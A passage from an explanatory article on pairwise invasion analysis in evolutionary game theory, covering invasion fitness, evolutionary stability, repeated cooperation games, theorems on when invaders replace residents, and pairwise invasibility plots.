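# Pairwise invasion analysis in evolutionary games

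## Games, populations and the comparison of a mutant with a resident

Pairwise invasion analysis is a method in evolutionary game theory, which studies how inherited or copied behaviours spread when the success of each depends on what others do. The researcher starts with a population in which all individuals behave alike, adds a few who behave differently, and works out whether the newcomers will become more common. The researcher then repeats the analysis with the two behaviours swapped. If there are more than two behaviours, each pair is analysed in this way. Biologists have used the method to study fighting, foraging and the sex ratio of offspring, and economists and computer scientists have used it to study cooperation.

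In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is a rule that determines what an individual does in each situation it may meet. The resident is the strategy that almost the whole population uses, and the mutant is the strategy that a few newcomers use. The term "mutant" applies even when no gene has changed and someone has just tried something new. A mutant invades if it becomes more common when rare.

Each comparison takes a line or two of arithmetic, while following a dozen competing strategies through time takes far more work and usually a computer. It would be convenient if the pairwise results determined what the whole population does, as they do for two strategies in a simple game.

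### Payoffs

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) wanted to explain why animals of the same species so rarely fight to kill. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer hold back when an opponent turns its unprotected side. The usual explanation was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species, but Maynard Smith and Price looked for an advantage to the individual animal. They found one using a payoff matrix, a table of what each strategy earns against each other strategy.

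They simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. A win brought 60 points and a serious injury cost 100, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved. Three of the strategies are enough here. Mouse fights only by harmless, conventional means and runs as soon as the opponent attacks in earnest. Hawk always attacks dangerously, and stops only when it is badly hurt or the opponent leaves. Retaliator fights conventionally but answers a dangerous attack in kind. The average payoffs to the strategy in each row, against the strategy in each column, were:

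| | against Mouse | against Hawk | against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |

In what follows, Π(A,B) means the payoff to strategy A when it meets strategy B, so Π(Hawk, Mouse) is 80.0.

The points stand for fitness, an individual's contribution to the next generation. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, thought that this made game theory easier to apply to animals than to people. Nobody knows how to measure money and a broken leg on one scale of human satisfaction, but a meal and a wound can both be measured, at least in principle, by their effect on an animal's number of offspring. The players also don't need to reason. An animal inherits its strategy, and in models of culture a person copies somebody who is doing well.

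### The replicator equation

Strategies with high payoffs spread. As they spread, they change the mix of opponents that everyone meets, and so they change the payoffs. The standard description of this feedback is the replicator equation. Suppose that individuals meet at random, and write x_i for the share of the population that has strategy i. The expected payoff of strategy i, written f_i, is then its payoff against each strategy weighted by that strategy's share. Write φ for the average payoff in the whole population. The equation is

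dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − φ).

A strategy's share thus grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. If a strategy earns 0.1 more than the average, its share grows by about 10 per cent per unit of time. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation in 1978, and Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it five years later. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) note that it had already appeared in population genetics and the study of chemical networks.

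The equation assumes an infinitely large population, random meetings and perfect inheritance. It contains no mutation, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. Invasion analysis therefore has to introduce the mutant explicitly.

### Invasion fitness

Suppose that a mutant M has a very small share x of a population of residents R. Nearly every opponent that anyone meets is a resident. The mutant therefore earns Π(M,R) and the resident earns Π(R,R), and the difference between them is the mutant's invasion fitness:

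s_R(M) = Π(M,R) − Π(R,R).

The subscript denotes the resident, and the letter in brackets denotes the mutant. While the mutant is rare, its share grows or shrinks exponentially at this rate, so it invades if the rate is positive and dies out if it is negative. The formula does not include the mutant's payoff against itself, because two rare mutants almost never meet.

Each column of the matrix above gives all the payoffs needed to compare mutants with that column's resident. In the Hawk column, a Hawk among Hawks averages −19.5 and a Mouse among Hawks averages 19.5, so the invasion fitness of Mouse is 39.0. The Mouse loses every fight it gets into, but it still does better than the Hawks because they keep injuring one another. In the Mouse column, the invasion fitness of Hawk is 80.0 − 29.0 = 51.0.

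Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, defines invasion fitness as the factor by which the mutant's whole lineage multiplies per generation, and compares it with 1 rather than 0. This definition extends invasion analysis beyond payoff matrices to populations with age classes, family groups or several interacting genes. In the simplest case, the factor is the mutant's fitness among residents divided by the residents' own fitness, which exceeds 1 exactly when the difference s_R(M) is positive.

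### Evolutionary stability and ties

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare mutant can invade once it is common. If every possible mutant has a negative invasion fitness, the resident is clearly an ESS. Ties are more awkward. When Π(M,R) = Π(R,R), the mutant and the resident do equally well against residents, and only the rare meetings with mutants can separate them. So a strategy R is an ESS if, for every mutant M, either

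Π(R,R) > Π(M,R),

or

Π(R,R) = Π(M,R) and Π(R,M) > Π(M,M).

The last inequality is a tie-break that requires the resident to do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. Maynard Smith and Price explained that this matters because a mutant that ties with the resident can become more common by chance, until mutants meet each other regularly and those meetings affect how well they do. Van Cleve calls the resident strategy a strict ESS when it wins the first comparison outright, and a weak ESS when it needs the tie-break.

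Economists already had a related concept, the Nash equilibrium. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no other strategy earns more against it than it earns against itself. Every ESS is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium is not an ESS if some mutant earns as much as the resident against the resident and at least as much as the resident against the mutant.

Neutral stability lies between the two. A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare mutant can do better than it, though some may do equally well. If the mutant and the resident earn the same payoff against the resident, the tie-break condition is only Π(R,M) ≥ Π(M,M). A neutral mutant earns exactly what the resident earns against both the resident and the mutant, so selection neither favours nor opposes it.

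Retaliator is neutrally stable, but it is not an ESS by the exact definition that Maynard Smith and Price gave. Earlier in the same article, they had called it an ESS because no other strategy does better in a population of Retaliators, "though Mouse does equally well". Because of that tie, the exact definition requires Retaliator to earn more against Mouse than Mouse earns against itself. Both earn 29.0, so Mouse can increase by drift.

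Once Mouse is common enough, Prober-Retaliator, a fourth strategy in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, does better than Retaliator. It fights conventionally but occasionally tries a dangerous attack, and presses on if the opponent does not hit back. It averages 26.9 against Retaliator, less than the 29.0 that Retaliators earn from each other, but 56.7 against Mouse. If Mouse has a share m of the population, a rare Prober-Retaliator is ahead when 26.9(1 − m) + 56.7m exceeds 29.0, which happens once m passes 7 per cent. Maynard Smith and Price gave the same threshold. They added that a real population would always contain some Mice, since young, old and sick animals have to behave that way whatever their genes.

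### Four outcomes for two strategies

Suppose now that the population contains only M and R, and that M has grown to some share x that need not be small. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − x)·s_R(M) − x·s_M(R)],

where s_M(R) = Π(R,M) − Π(M,M) is the invasion fitness of the old resident as a rare type among mutants. The factor x(1 − x) is positive whenever both strategies are present, so the sign of the square bracket decides which of them is growing. At x = 0 the bracket equals s_R(M), and at x = 1 it equals −s_M(R). In between it follows a straight line, which can cross zero at most once. This is why two comparisons, each made where one of the strategies is vanishingly rare, are enough to tell the whole story between them. (If payoffs depended on x along a curve, the argument would fail.)

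| M among R: s_R(M) | R among M: s_M(R) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | M replaces R |
| positive | positive | M and R coexist |
| negative | negative | each is stable against the other |
| zero | zero | neutrality: neither has an advantage at any share |

A negative s_R(M) with a positive s_M(R) is replacement with the names exchanged: R wins.

Where the two signs agree and are not zero, the bracket vanishes at one intermediate share of the mutant,

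x₀ = s_R(M) / (s_R(M) + s_M(R)).

The hawk–dove game is the classic case of coexistence. Two animals contest a resource worth V. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or losing C through injury, with C greater than V, so each earns (V − C)/2 on average. A Hawk takes V from a Dove, which gets 0, and two Doves share the resource, earning V/2 each. A rare Hawk among Doves has an invasion fitness of V − V/2 = V/2, and a rare Dove among Hawks has 0 − (V − C)/2 = (C − V)/2. Both are positive, so each strategy can invade the other, which is called mutual invasibility. The share of Hawks settles at x₀ = V/C, which falls as C rises.

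In the 1973 simulation, Hawk and Mouse can each invade the other, with invasion fitnesses of 51.0 for Hawk and 39.0 for Mouse. A population of just these two would therefore settle at 51/90, or about 57 per cent, Hawks. Both strategies would then average about 23.6 points, compared with 29.0 in a population of Mice alone, so selection does not necessarily raise the average payoff.

The same balance can arise within each animal. Suppose that every individual plays Hawk with probability V/C and Dove otherwise. Against these residents, every mutant earns the same as a resident does, so the first comparison is a tie and the tie-break decides. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with some other probability p, a resident earns (C/2)(V/C − p)² more than another such mutant does. This difference is positive because p ≠ V/C, so the mixed strategy is an ESS.

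When both invasion fitnesses are negative, the mutant dies out if its frequency starts below x₀ and takes over if it starts above. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this threshold an invasion barrier and the situation bistability. For example, Hawk has an invasion fitness of −47.1 among Retaliators, and Retaliator has one of −2.8 among Hawks, so the barrier for Retaliators is 2.8/49.9, or just under 6 per cent. A strategy can thus be an ESS and still lose to a mutant that arrives in large enough numbers. Maynard Smith concluded that when a game has more than one ESS, the population's initial composition determines which one it reaches.

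If s_R(M) is zero and s_M(R) is negative, the bracket is zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else. The mutant then spreads, but slowly at first, because it has an advantage only when it meets other mutants. If s_M(R) is positive instead, the mutant disappears, and R is an ESS by the tie-break.

### A worked example: three strategies in a repeated game

The donation game is a minimal model of cooperation. Each of two players chooses either to help the other (cooperate) or to refuse (defect). A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. Two cooperators therefore earn 2 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator earns −1 and the defector earns 3. Whatever the other player does, a player earns 1 more by defecting. The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is always better for the individual, although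 both players would be better off if both cooperated.

Repetition changes the reckoning. Suppose that after each round the same two players go on to another with probability 0.9, which gives ten rounds on average. Players can now respond to what happened before. Three strategies have dominated the literature:

- ALLD always defects.
- ALLC always cooperates.
- TFT, short for tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the other player's previous move.

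To keep the numbers comparable with those of a single round, García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, multiply the expected total by one minus the continuation probability, here 0.1. Two players who cooperate throughout collect 2 in each of ten rounds on average, and 20 × 0.1 = 2. When ALLD meets TFT, ALLD gains 3 in the first round and neither player gains anything afterwards, which gives ALLD 0.3 and TFT −0.1. The full payoff matrix is:

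| | against ALLD | against TFT | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| TFT | −0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| ALLC | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Subtracting from each column what the resident of that column earns against itself gives the invasion fitness of every mutant among every resident:

| Mutant | among ALLD | among TFT | among ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | −1.7 | +1 |
| TFT | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| ALLC | −1 | 0 | 0 |

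The subtraction does not change the dynamics. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that adding a constant to a whole column of the payoff matrix leaves the replicator equation unchanged. The invasion fitnesses alone therefore determine every solution of the three-strategy equation, provided that we know their values and not just their signs.

ALLD replaces ALLC. ALLD has an invasion fitness of +1 among cooperators, and ALLC has −1 among defectors. A defector saves the cost of helping no matter whom it meets, so its advantage is 1 at every mixture of the two. ALLD grows from one in a thousand to half the population in about seven units of time.

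ALLD and TFT resist each other. A lone TFT player among defectors loses 0.1 by cooperating once for nothing. A lone defector among TFT players gains 0.3 from its one successful exploitation and forfeits the 2 that everyone else is earning. The barrier for TFT is 0.1/(0.1 + 1.7) = 1/18, so TFT spreads among defectors only if it starts with more than about 5.6 per cent of the population. ALLD needs more than 17/18 to spread among TFT players. The two strategies resist each other, but very unequally. (In a finite population, chance alone can carry a few TFT players over so low a barrier, and the fixation probability measures how often a single mutant's descendants go on to take over.)

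The barrier depends heavily on how long the game lasts. With benefit b, cost c and continuation probability δ, the barrier is (1 − δ)c / (δ(b − c)). For b = 3 and c = 1, it falls from 1/2 at δ = 0.5 to 1/198 at δ = 0.99. It reaches 1 at δ = 1/3, and at any lower δ TFT cannot resist invasion by defectors.

At the other extreme, the barrier vanishes when the game is repeated forever, because the loss in the first round no longer affects the average payoff. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) studied the same three strategies in this setting in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. TFT then earns the same as ALLD against ALLD and more than ALLD against TFT, so ALLD fails the tie-break. Toupo and colleagues attribute this to ignoring the first round.

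TFT and ALLC each earn 2 against themselves and 2 against each other, because neither defects first and so TFT never retaliates. Each is therefore a neutral mutant of the other. Among the three strategies, ALLD is a strict ESS, TFT is neutrally stable, and ALLC is unstable because ALLD invades it.

Those results hold for this list of strategies and might change with a longer one. García and Traulsen also consider a player that defects in the first round and copies the opponent afterwards. Against ALLD and against its own kind, this player defects in every round, as ALLD does. It is therefore a neutral mutant of ALLD, and ALLD is no longer an ESS when it is included. García and van Veelen (2018) explain in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that no strategy is an ESS when every possible rule for playing the repeated game is allowed.

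A common way to draw such results uses an arrow for the direction of selection and a dashed line for a neutral pair. For the three strategies the drawing looks like this, with a circle for the invasion barrier:

```
ALLC ─────────▶ ALLD     ALLD replaces ALLC
ALLD ◀──○─────▶ TFT      barrier at a TFT share of 1/18
TFT  ─ ─ ─ ─ ─  ALLC     neutral
```

ALLD is the only one of the three strategies that no rare mutant can invade, either by selection or by drift. TFT can drift to ALLC, and ALLC falls to ALLD. Yet in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak studied the same strategies in finite populations with mutation and observed cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. Selection opposes the first step until TFT is past its barrier. Toupo and colleagues add that the population spent nearly all its time close to TFT, even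 though the model slightly reduced TFT's payoff for being the more complicated strategy. The arrows describe the dynamics correctly for any two of these strategies, but they may not predict what a population will do when all three are present.

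## When a successful invader replaces the resident

In a matrix game with two strategies, the two invasion fitnesses determine the outcome because the mutant's advantage changes linearly with its frequency. Many ecological models lack this linearity because population sizes change and animals deplete their food. Invasion fitness measures the mutant's growth rate only while it is too rare to affect these conditions, so a mutant that does well among residents may do badly once it has changed them.

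Even if a mutant can invade the resident and the resident cannot invade the mutant, the mutant may fail to take over. Geritz (2005), in *Resident-invader dynamics and the coexistence of similar strategies*, describes two ways this happens. The mutant may spread and then coexist with the resident, even though a few residents could not invade a population made up only of mutants. Ecologists call this unprotected coexistence. Or the mutant's arrival may shift the residents to a different stable state in which the mutant cannot survive, so it dies out. Geritz proved that when the mutant closely resembles the resident, invasion fitness does predict the final outcome as well as the initial spread.

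### Why similar traits have opposite invasion fitnesses

Let x be the resident's value of a trait, such as body size or the effort an animal puts into feeding its young, and let y be the mutant's. In models where population size can change, the invasion fitness s_x(y) is the long-run growth rate, per individual, of a rare type y in a settled population of x. A settled resident population neither grows nor shrinks, so s_x(x) = 0 and there is no resident growth rate to subtract from the mutant's.

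Write D(x) for the slope of invasion fitness, that is, the rate at which s_x(y) changes with y at the point y = x. If y is close to x, then

s_x(y) ≈ D(x)(y − x).

Now swap the roles, so that y is the resident and x the rare type. The same rule gives s_y(x) ≈ D(y)(x − y). Because y is close to x, D(y) differs from D(x) only by an amount proportional to y − x. Multiplying that difference by x − y gives a term proportional to the square of the trait difference, which is small enough to drop. What remains is

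s_y(x) ≈ −D(x)(y − x).

The invasion fitness of y against x and that of x against y are equal in size and opposite in sign, so if y can invade x, then x cannot return once y is common.

A simple model of competition for food shows how good the approximation is. Suppose that a population with trait x, living alone, settles at a size of exp(−x²/2), and that competition between individuals with traits x and y is exp(−(x − y)²/2) times as strong as between identical individuals. An individual's growth rate is 1 − C/K, where C is the total competition it meets and K is the size at which its own type would settle alone. The invasion fitness is then s_x(y) = 1 − exp(x(y − x)), and its slope at y = x is D(x) = −x. For a resident at 1 and a mutant at 0.9, the approximation gives 0.1 for the mutant and −0.1 for the resident's return. The exact values are 0.095 and −0.094.

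### Fast totals and slow shares

These two numbers describe the ends of an invasion, when one type or the other is rare. To cover the middle, let p be the mutant's share of the population and write f(y) and f(x) for the two types' growth rates under whatever conditions hold at the moment. With growth rates in place of payoffs, the replicator equation becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[f(y) − f(x)].

Because the two traits are nearly the same, the difference in the bracket is small, and the share p changes slowly. If something pushes the total number of individuals away from its steady value, births and deaths bring it back at their ordinary speed, which is much faster. This separation of time scales lets mathematicians treat the total as if it had already settled at every moment while p changes.

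It also matters little to the total how it divides between mutants and residents, because they are almost interchangeable. The total therefore stays near its old value throughout the invasion, and so do the food supply and everything else that depends on it. The difference f(y) − f(x) then stays close to s_x(y), the value it had at the start, which gives

dp/dt ≈ p(1 − p)D(x)(y − x).

Because the sign of the right-hand side does not depend on p, a mutant that increases when rare keeps increasing until it has replaced the resident.

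In the competition model, the total population returns to its steady value after a disturbance at a rate of about 1 per unit of time. A mutant with trait value 0.9 takes about 73 units to grow from one in a thousand to half the population. Its growth-rate advantage falls only from 0.095 to 0.094 during the invasion, while the total population rises from 0.61 to 0.67. Halving the trait difference between mutant and resident roughly doubles the time the mutant takes but does not change how fast the total population recovers.

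### The theorem and its assumptions

Geritz, Gyllenberg and colleagues (2002), in *Invasion dynamics and attractor inheritance*, proved the part of this argument that concerns the total. If the mutant is similar enough to the resident, the combined number of mutants and residents stays as close as one likes to the resident's old attractor, meaning the state or cycle of states to which the resident population returned after a small disturbance. They called this the Tube Theorem because, on a graph of mutant numbers against resident numbers, the population stays within a narrow strip.

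The proof of the Tube Theorem treats the mixed population as a resident population that suffers a small error at every time step. The error shrinks as the mutant's trait approaches the resident's, and a population near an attractor stays near it even if small errors continue indefinitely. The proof mainly requires that the numbers in one generation depend continuously on those in the last, and that a mutant with exactly the resident's trait is indistinguishable from a resident. The theorem does not establish replacement, since the two types could still coexist inside the strip.

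Geritz supplied the missing step three years later, for populations without age classes or other internal structure. Suppose that:

- the resident has settled at a steady size, to which it returns at an exponential rate after a small disturbance;
- each type's growth rate depends smoothly on its trait and on the environment;
- D(x) is not zero;
- y is close enough to x.

If s_x(y) is positive, every mixed population that starts near the resident's steady size ends up consisting of y alone. Geritz called this "invasion implies fixation", and others call it "invasion implies substitution". How near the population must start to that steady size depends on the resident.

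When several traits can mutate together, D(x) is a vector that points in the direction of change selection favours most. A mutant that differs from the resident at right angles to D(x) has no first-order fitness advantage, and the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem covers mutations in any other direction if they are small enough, and the closer the direction is to a right angle with D(x), the smaller the mutation must be.

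Fabio Dercole and Sergio Rinaldi proved a version of this result that allows several coexisting residents in a 2008 book. Ito, Dieckmann and Metz (2020) summarise its conditions in *Lotka–Volterra approximations for evolutionary trait-substitution processes*. Selection on each resident must have a definite direction, and the disturbance a mutant causes must be weak compared with how fast the community recovers. The residents must also differ clearly from one another, and none of them may be very scarce.

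Ito and colleagues removed those last two restrictions. They sorted the residents into well-separated clusters of similar types and showed that a mutant replaces every other member of its cluster if the gain from the slope of fitness exceeds two error terms. One comes from the curvature of fitness and the other from the shift in population numbers, and both grow with the square of the differences within a cluster. The team also calculated how large those differences can be before the population numbers shift too far. This limit is proportional to the square of the recovery rate, so if nothing else changes, it is a quarter as large for a community that recovers half as fast.

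Age or size classes cause a different problem. Suppose a mutation with no effect first arises in a few young animals, in a species whose old animals no longer breed. Its share of the whole population will rise for a time simply because its first carriers were young. The share then no longer changes only slowly, so the argument about time scales fails. Priklopil and Lehmann (2020) repaired the argument in *Invasion implies substitution in ecological communities with class-structured populations* by weighting each class by its reproductive value, which is the long-run contribution of its members to future generations. The weighted share of a mutation with no effect stays exactly constant, so only selection can change it. For mutations of small effect, the weighted share follows the same equation as before, with a constant slope that depends only on the resident population.

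Their proof covers a single trait in a very large, well-mixed population with finitely many classes, where each individual carries one copy of the gene. The population may belong to a community of several species, as long as the whole community is at a stable equilibrium. In *Resident-Invader Dynamics in Infinite Dimensional Systems*, Cantrell, Cosner and Lam give sufficient conditions for one of two similar types to exclude the other in models with infinitely many dimensions, which are needed when individuals vary continuously in age or location.

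Few real populations stay at equilibrium. *Resident-invader dynamics of similar strategies in fluctuating environments* (Cai and Geritz, 2020) extends the theorem to populations that cycle, behave chaotically or live in randomly changing environments. Invasion fitness is then the mutant's long-term average growth rate, and the resident must neither grow nor come close to extinction in the long run. The total population may fluctuate widely, but the mutant's share still changes slowly, so many fluctuations average out before that share has changed much.

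One example is a population of bacteria in a tank with a randomly varying supply of nutrient. The per-capita growth rate is proportional to the nutrient concentration, and the per-capita rate of loss through death and outflow is constant. Because the resident population has no net growth in the long run, the average concentration must be at the level where its growth balances its losses. A mutant can invade if its growth balances its losses at a lower concentration. A successful invader always replaces the resident in this model, because it lowers the average concentration to a level at which the resident cannot survive.

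### One replacement after another

If mutations are so rare that each invasion finishes before the next mutant appears, the population has a single trait value nearly all the time. It jumps from one value to the next, and theorists call this series of jumps a trait substitution sequence. In the competition model, D(x) = −x, so a population that starts at 1 moves down in small steps towards 0. Priklopil and Lehmann distinguish three time scales in such a sequence. Population numbers settle on the fastest, a mutant replaces its ancestor on a slower one, and the trait changes over many replacements on the slowest.

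The equations used so far treat the number of mutants as a smooth quantity, but a new mutant is a single individual that may die before it breeds. Ripa and Dieckmann (2013), in *Mutant Invasions and Adaptive Dynamics in Variable Environments*, point out that even advantageous genes generally have a low chance of success. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, a mutant replaces a resident 5 per cent more often than a resident replaces a mutant. A single mutant then has a fixation probability of about 4.8 per cent, so roughly 19 in 20 such mutants die out. If the mutants reach 100, their chance of being lost falls below 1 per cent. The theorem therefore describes what happens after the early stage, in which chance decides whether the invasion gets going.

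Nicolas Champagnat proved in 2006 that a large population whose members are born, compete and die at random follows a trait substitution sequence when mutations are rare. The proof divides an invasion into three stages. While the mutants are few, each one founds a family line that grows or dies out independently of the others. If mutants have birth rate b and a lower death rate d, a line survives with probability (b − d)/b. Once the mutants are a noticeable fraction of the population, random events average out, and the population closely follows ordinary differential equations almost all the way to the mutant's steady state. Finally, the last residents are too few to affect the rest of the population, and their lines die out at random.

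All this takes a time proportional to the logarithm of the population size, and that logarithm is about 14 for a million individuals. Champagnat's theorem requires the wait between mutations to be much longer than this time, but shorter than the very long time chance alone would take to drive the resident away from its steady size. For the middle stage, Champagnat assumed that a mutant able to invade also replaces the resident. The theorem on similar traits shows when that assumption is justified.

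*Evolution of a trait distributed over a large fragmented population* (Lambert, Leman and colleagues, 2026) extends the trait substitution sequence to a population split into patches, each with the same fixed number of individuals. Mutants and migrants are both rare, so a patch has time to become uniform before the next newcomer arrives. A patch's trait can change when a local mutant takes over, or when a migrant carrying the trait of another patch does. Each patch therefore has its own trait substitution sequence, and migration couples these sequences.

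As the number of patches grows without limit, each migrant's trait becomes a random draw from the distribution of traits across all patches. Given that distribution, any few patches evolve independently of one another. If mutations have small effects and migration is slower still, a patch's trait changes steadily under selection, but it also fluctuates by chance and jumps when a migrant succeeds.

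Because patches are small, an unfavourable mutant can also take over by luck, so a patch does not always evolve in the direction selection favours. Even when migrants differ greatly from the residents they meet, a successful invader replaces the resident in this model. Within a patch, one trait's advantage over another does not depend on how common each trait is, so the two cannot coexist indefinitely.

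### Where replacement fails

The assumption of similarity fails when traits differ greatly. In the competition model with a resident at 1, every mutant with a lower trait value can invade. A mutant between 0 and 1 then replaces the resident, but a mutant below 0 does not. For a mutant at −0.5, the two invasion fitnesses are 0.78 and 0.53. Both are positive because the two types are so different that they hardly compete, so they coexist. The squared term that the approximation dropped is too large to ignore here. In models where growth rates are not linear in population sizes, even checking invasion in both directions may mislead, because the total population may move far from its old value and unprotected coexistence is possible.

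Near a singular strategy, a trait value where D is zero, a mutant can be arbitrarily similar to the resident and still fail to replace it. The term that gave the two invasion fitnesses opposite signs vanishes at that value, so the squared terms determine the signs. In the competition model, the singular strategy is 0. A resident at 0.05 and a mutant at −0.05 are 0.1 apart, the same distance as between 1 and 0.9, but each can invade the other with a fitness of 0.005. Geritz showed that the signs of both invasion fitnesses are normally enough to predict the outcome near such a point, and that the possible outcomes are replacement in either direction, coexistence and bistability. Cai and Geritz found that the mutant's share in coexistence follows the same formula as in a two-strategy matrix game. If certain squared terms also cancel, unprotected coexistence becomes possible again.

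When there are several stable states, a mutant can invade successfully and still die out. Mylius and Diekmann (2001), in *The Resident Strikes Back*, modelled competition between annual organisms, which breed after one year and die, and biennials, which do so after two. The annuals on their own alternate between two population sizes, so every other year is a good one. Biennials with the right timing meet the good years more often, so they can invade even if they survive less well or have fewer offspring than the annuals. If they are much inferior, the two types can coexist. If they are only slightly inferior, their spread shifts the annuals' cycle, the biennials lose the advantage of their timing, and they die out. The annuals remain, "invasible, yet invincible", and another mutant can start the process again.

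The Tube Theorem rules out most such switches, but only when the trait changes in small steps. Geritz and colleagues explained the case of one-year and two-year life cycles by the lack of intermediate strategies. Even small steps can lead to a switch, because the resident's steady state can disappear as the trait evolves.

Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen studied a population of this kind, in which individuals reproduce better when there are more of them. In one version of the model, the growth rate per individual is rN/(1 + N) − 1 − N, where N is the population size and r measures fertility. At r = 4.5 the population has a stable size of 2, and it dies out if it falls below 0.5. As r decreases, the stable size and this threshold move closer together until they meet at N = 1 when r = 4. With any lower r, the population goes extinct from every starting size. Mutants that are less fertile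 but suffer less from competition can replace one another until the population reaches the point where the stable size and the threshold meet. The next invader then drives both the resident and itself extinct, which theorists call evolutionary suicide. This violates the assumption that the resident has a stable state to return to. Close to that point, where recovery is slow, the mutational steps that the theorem allows become unrealistically small.

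Dercole and colleagues studied another model, in which the resident population can have two stable sizes, each forming a branch as the trait varies. Evolution on one branch pushes the trait to a point where that branch ends. An invader then shifts the population to the other branch and dies out, and selection there pushes the trait in the opposite direction. The population can repeat this cycle indefinitely, although every replacement obeys the theorem.

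In 1998 Michael Doebeli published a counterexample from metapopulation theory, which deals with local populations linked by migration, showing that rare mutants can invade without achieving evolutionary success. Geritz and colleagues class it as a case in which "the resident strikes back". The mutant spreads at first, but the resident then moves to another attractor, where the mutant cannot survive. They also note that this happens near a sudden change in the resident's attractor. The counterexample therefore violates the theorem's assumption that the attractor changes smoothly with the trait, so it does not contradict the theorem.

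Chaotic populations can undergo such sudden changes very often, and invasion itself may be hard to define for them. Geritz and colleagues note that one starting number of mutants may lead to invasion and an almost identical number to extinction. A mutant that invades may also fall back to tiny numbers between outbursts, when chance can easily eliminate it. They suspected that a little random variation in the environment would remove many of these problems. The later theorem of Cai and Geritz covers chaotic residents, for almost every starting state and a sufficiently small trait difference, but its equations allow mutants to become arbitrarily rare without dying out.

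## Continuous traits and pairwise invasibility plots

Invasion fitness normally shows which of two similar traits will replace the other. But a trait such as body size can take infinitely many values, so a researcher cannot list every pair in a table. A pairwise invasibility plot shows all the pairs at once, with the resident's trait x on the horizontal axis and the mutant's trait y on the vertical axis. The researcher shades each point where the invasion fitness s_x(y) is positive.

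Pairwise invasibility plots belong to adaptive dynamics, an approach to evolution by small mutations that developed in the 1990s. Van Tienderen and De Jong had already drawn one in 1986 for a problem about sex ratios. In 1990 Hofbauer and Sigmund proposed an equation in which a trait moves in whichever direction most raises a rare mutant's payoff. In 1996 Metz and co-authors described the geometry of the plots and how a population can split into two types. The same year, Dieckmann and Law derived an equation for the speed of change from the births, deaths and mutations of individuals. *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree* (Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues, 1998) then classified the points at which a population can stop evolving or split.

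### Drawing and reading a plot

The snowdrift game is a convenient example because its whole plot follows from a little algebra. A snowdrift has trapped two drivers, one on each side, and each can shovel or stay in the car. If the other driver shovels, it is best to stay in the car, but shovelling alone is better than waiting for spring. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, studied a continuous version in which each player chooses how much to invest, here from 0 (nothing) to 1 (full effort). A player who invests x with a partner who invests y earns

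B(x + y) − C(x).

The benefit B depends on the joint investment and the cost C only on the player's own. EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of online tutorials, gives yeast as an example. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme that turns the sugar around them into food, and cells that secrete little of the enzyme eat the food too. If the benefit depended only on the partner's investment, the game would be a continuous prisoner's dilemma, and a player could earn more only by investing less.

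Take B(z) = b2z² + b1z and C(x) = c2x² + c1x. A rare mutant that invests y meets only residents that invest x, so its invasion fitness is

s_x(y) = [B(x + y) − C(y)] − [B(2x) − C(x)],

which factorises into

s_x(y) = (y − x)[(b2 − c2)y + (3b2 − c2)x + b1 − c1].

Hauert (2013), in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, simulated the game with several sets of values. In game 1, b2 = −1.5, b1 = 7, c2 = −1 and c1 = 4.6. In game 2, b2 = −1.4, b1 = 6, c2 = −1.6 and c1 = 4.56. The invasion fitnesses are then

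game 1: s_x(y) = (y − x)(2.4 − 3.5x − 0.5y)

game 2: s_x(y) = (y − x)(1.44 − 2.6x + 0.2y).

Each is zero on two straight lines. One is the diagonal y = x, where the mutant is identical to the resident, and the other is the line on which the second bracket vanishes. The sign can change only across these lines. On a coarse grid, with plus signs in place of shading, the two plots look like this:

```
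                  Game 1                         Game 2
mutant
 1.0      +   +   +   −   −   0         +   +   +   +   −   0
 0.8      +   +   +   −   0   +         +   +   +   +   0   +
 0.6      +   +   +   0   +   +         +   +   +   0   +   +
 0.4      +   +   0   −   +   +         +   +   0   +   +   +
 0.2      +   0   −   −   +   +         +   0   −   +   +   +
 0.0      0   −   −   −   +   +         0   −   −   +   +   +

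resident 0.0 0.2 0.4 0.6 0.8 1.0       0.0 0.2 0.4 0.6 0.8 1.0
```

Each column of a plot shows which mutants can invade a given resident. In both games, residents that invest 0.2 can be invaded by every mutant that invests more, but not by one that invests nothing. If mutations are small, only the signs next to the diagonal matter. At 0.2 the plus is above the diagonal, so a slightly more generous mutant takes over and becomes the new resident, whose column is the next one to the right. At 0.8 the plus is below the diagonal, so investment falls. Both populations therefore approach 0.6. On this grid, the two plots differ only in the 0.6 column, where no mutant can invade in game 1 and every mutant can invade in game 2.

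### The selection gradient and singular strategies

The slope D(x) from the theorem on replacement is known as the selection gradient, and its sign is the sign just above the diagonal. In the snowdrift game

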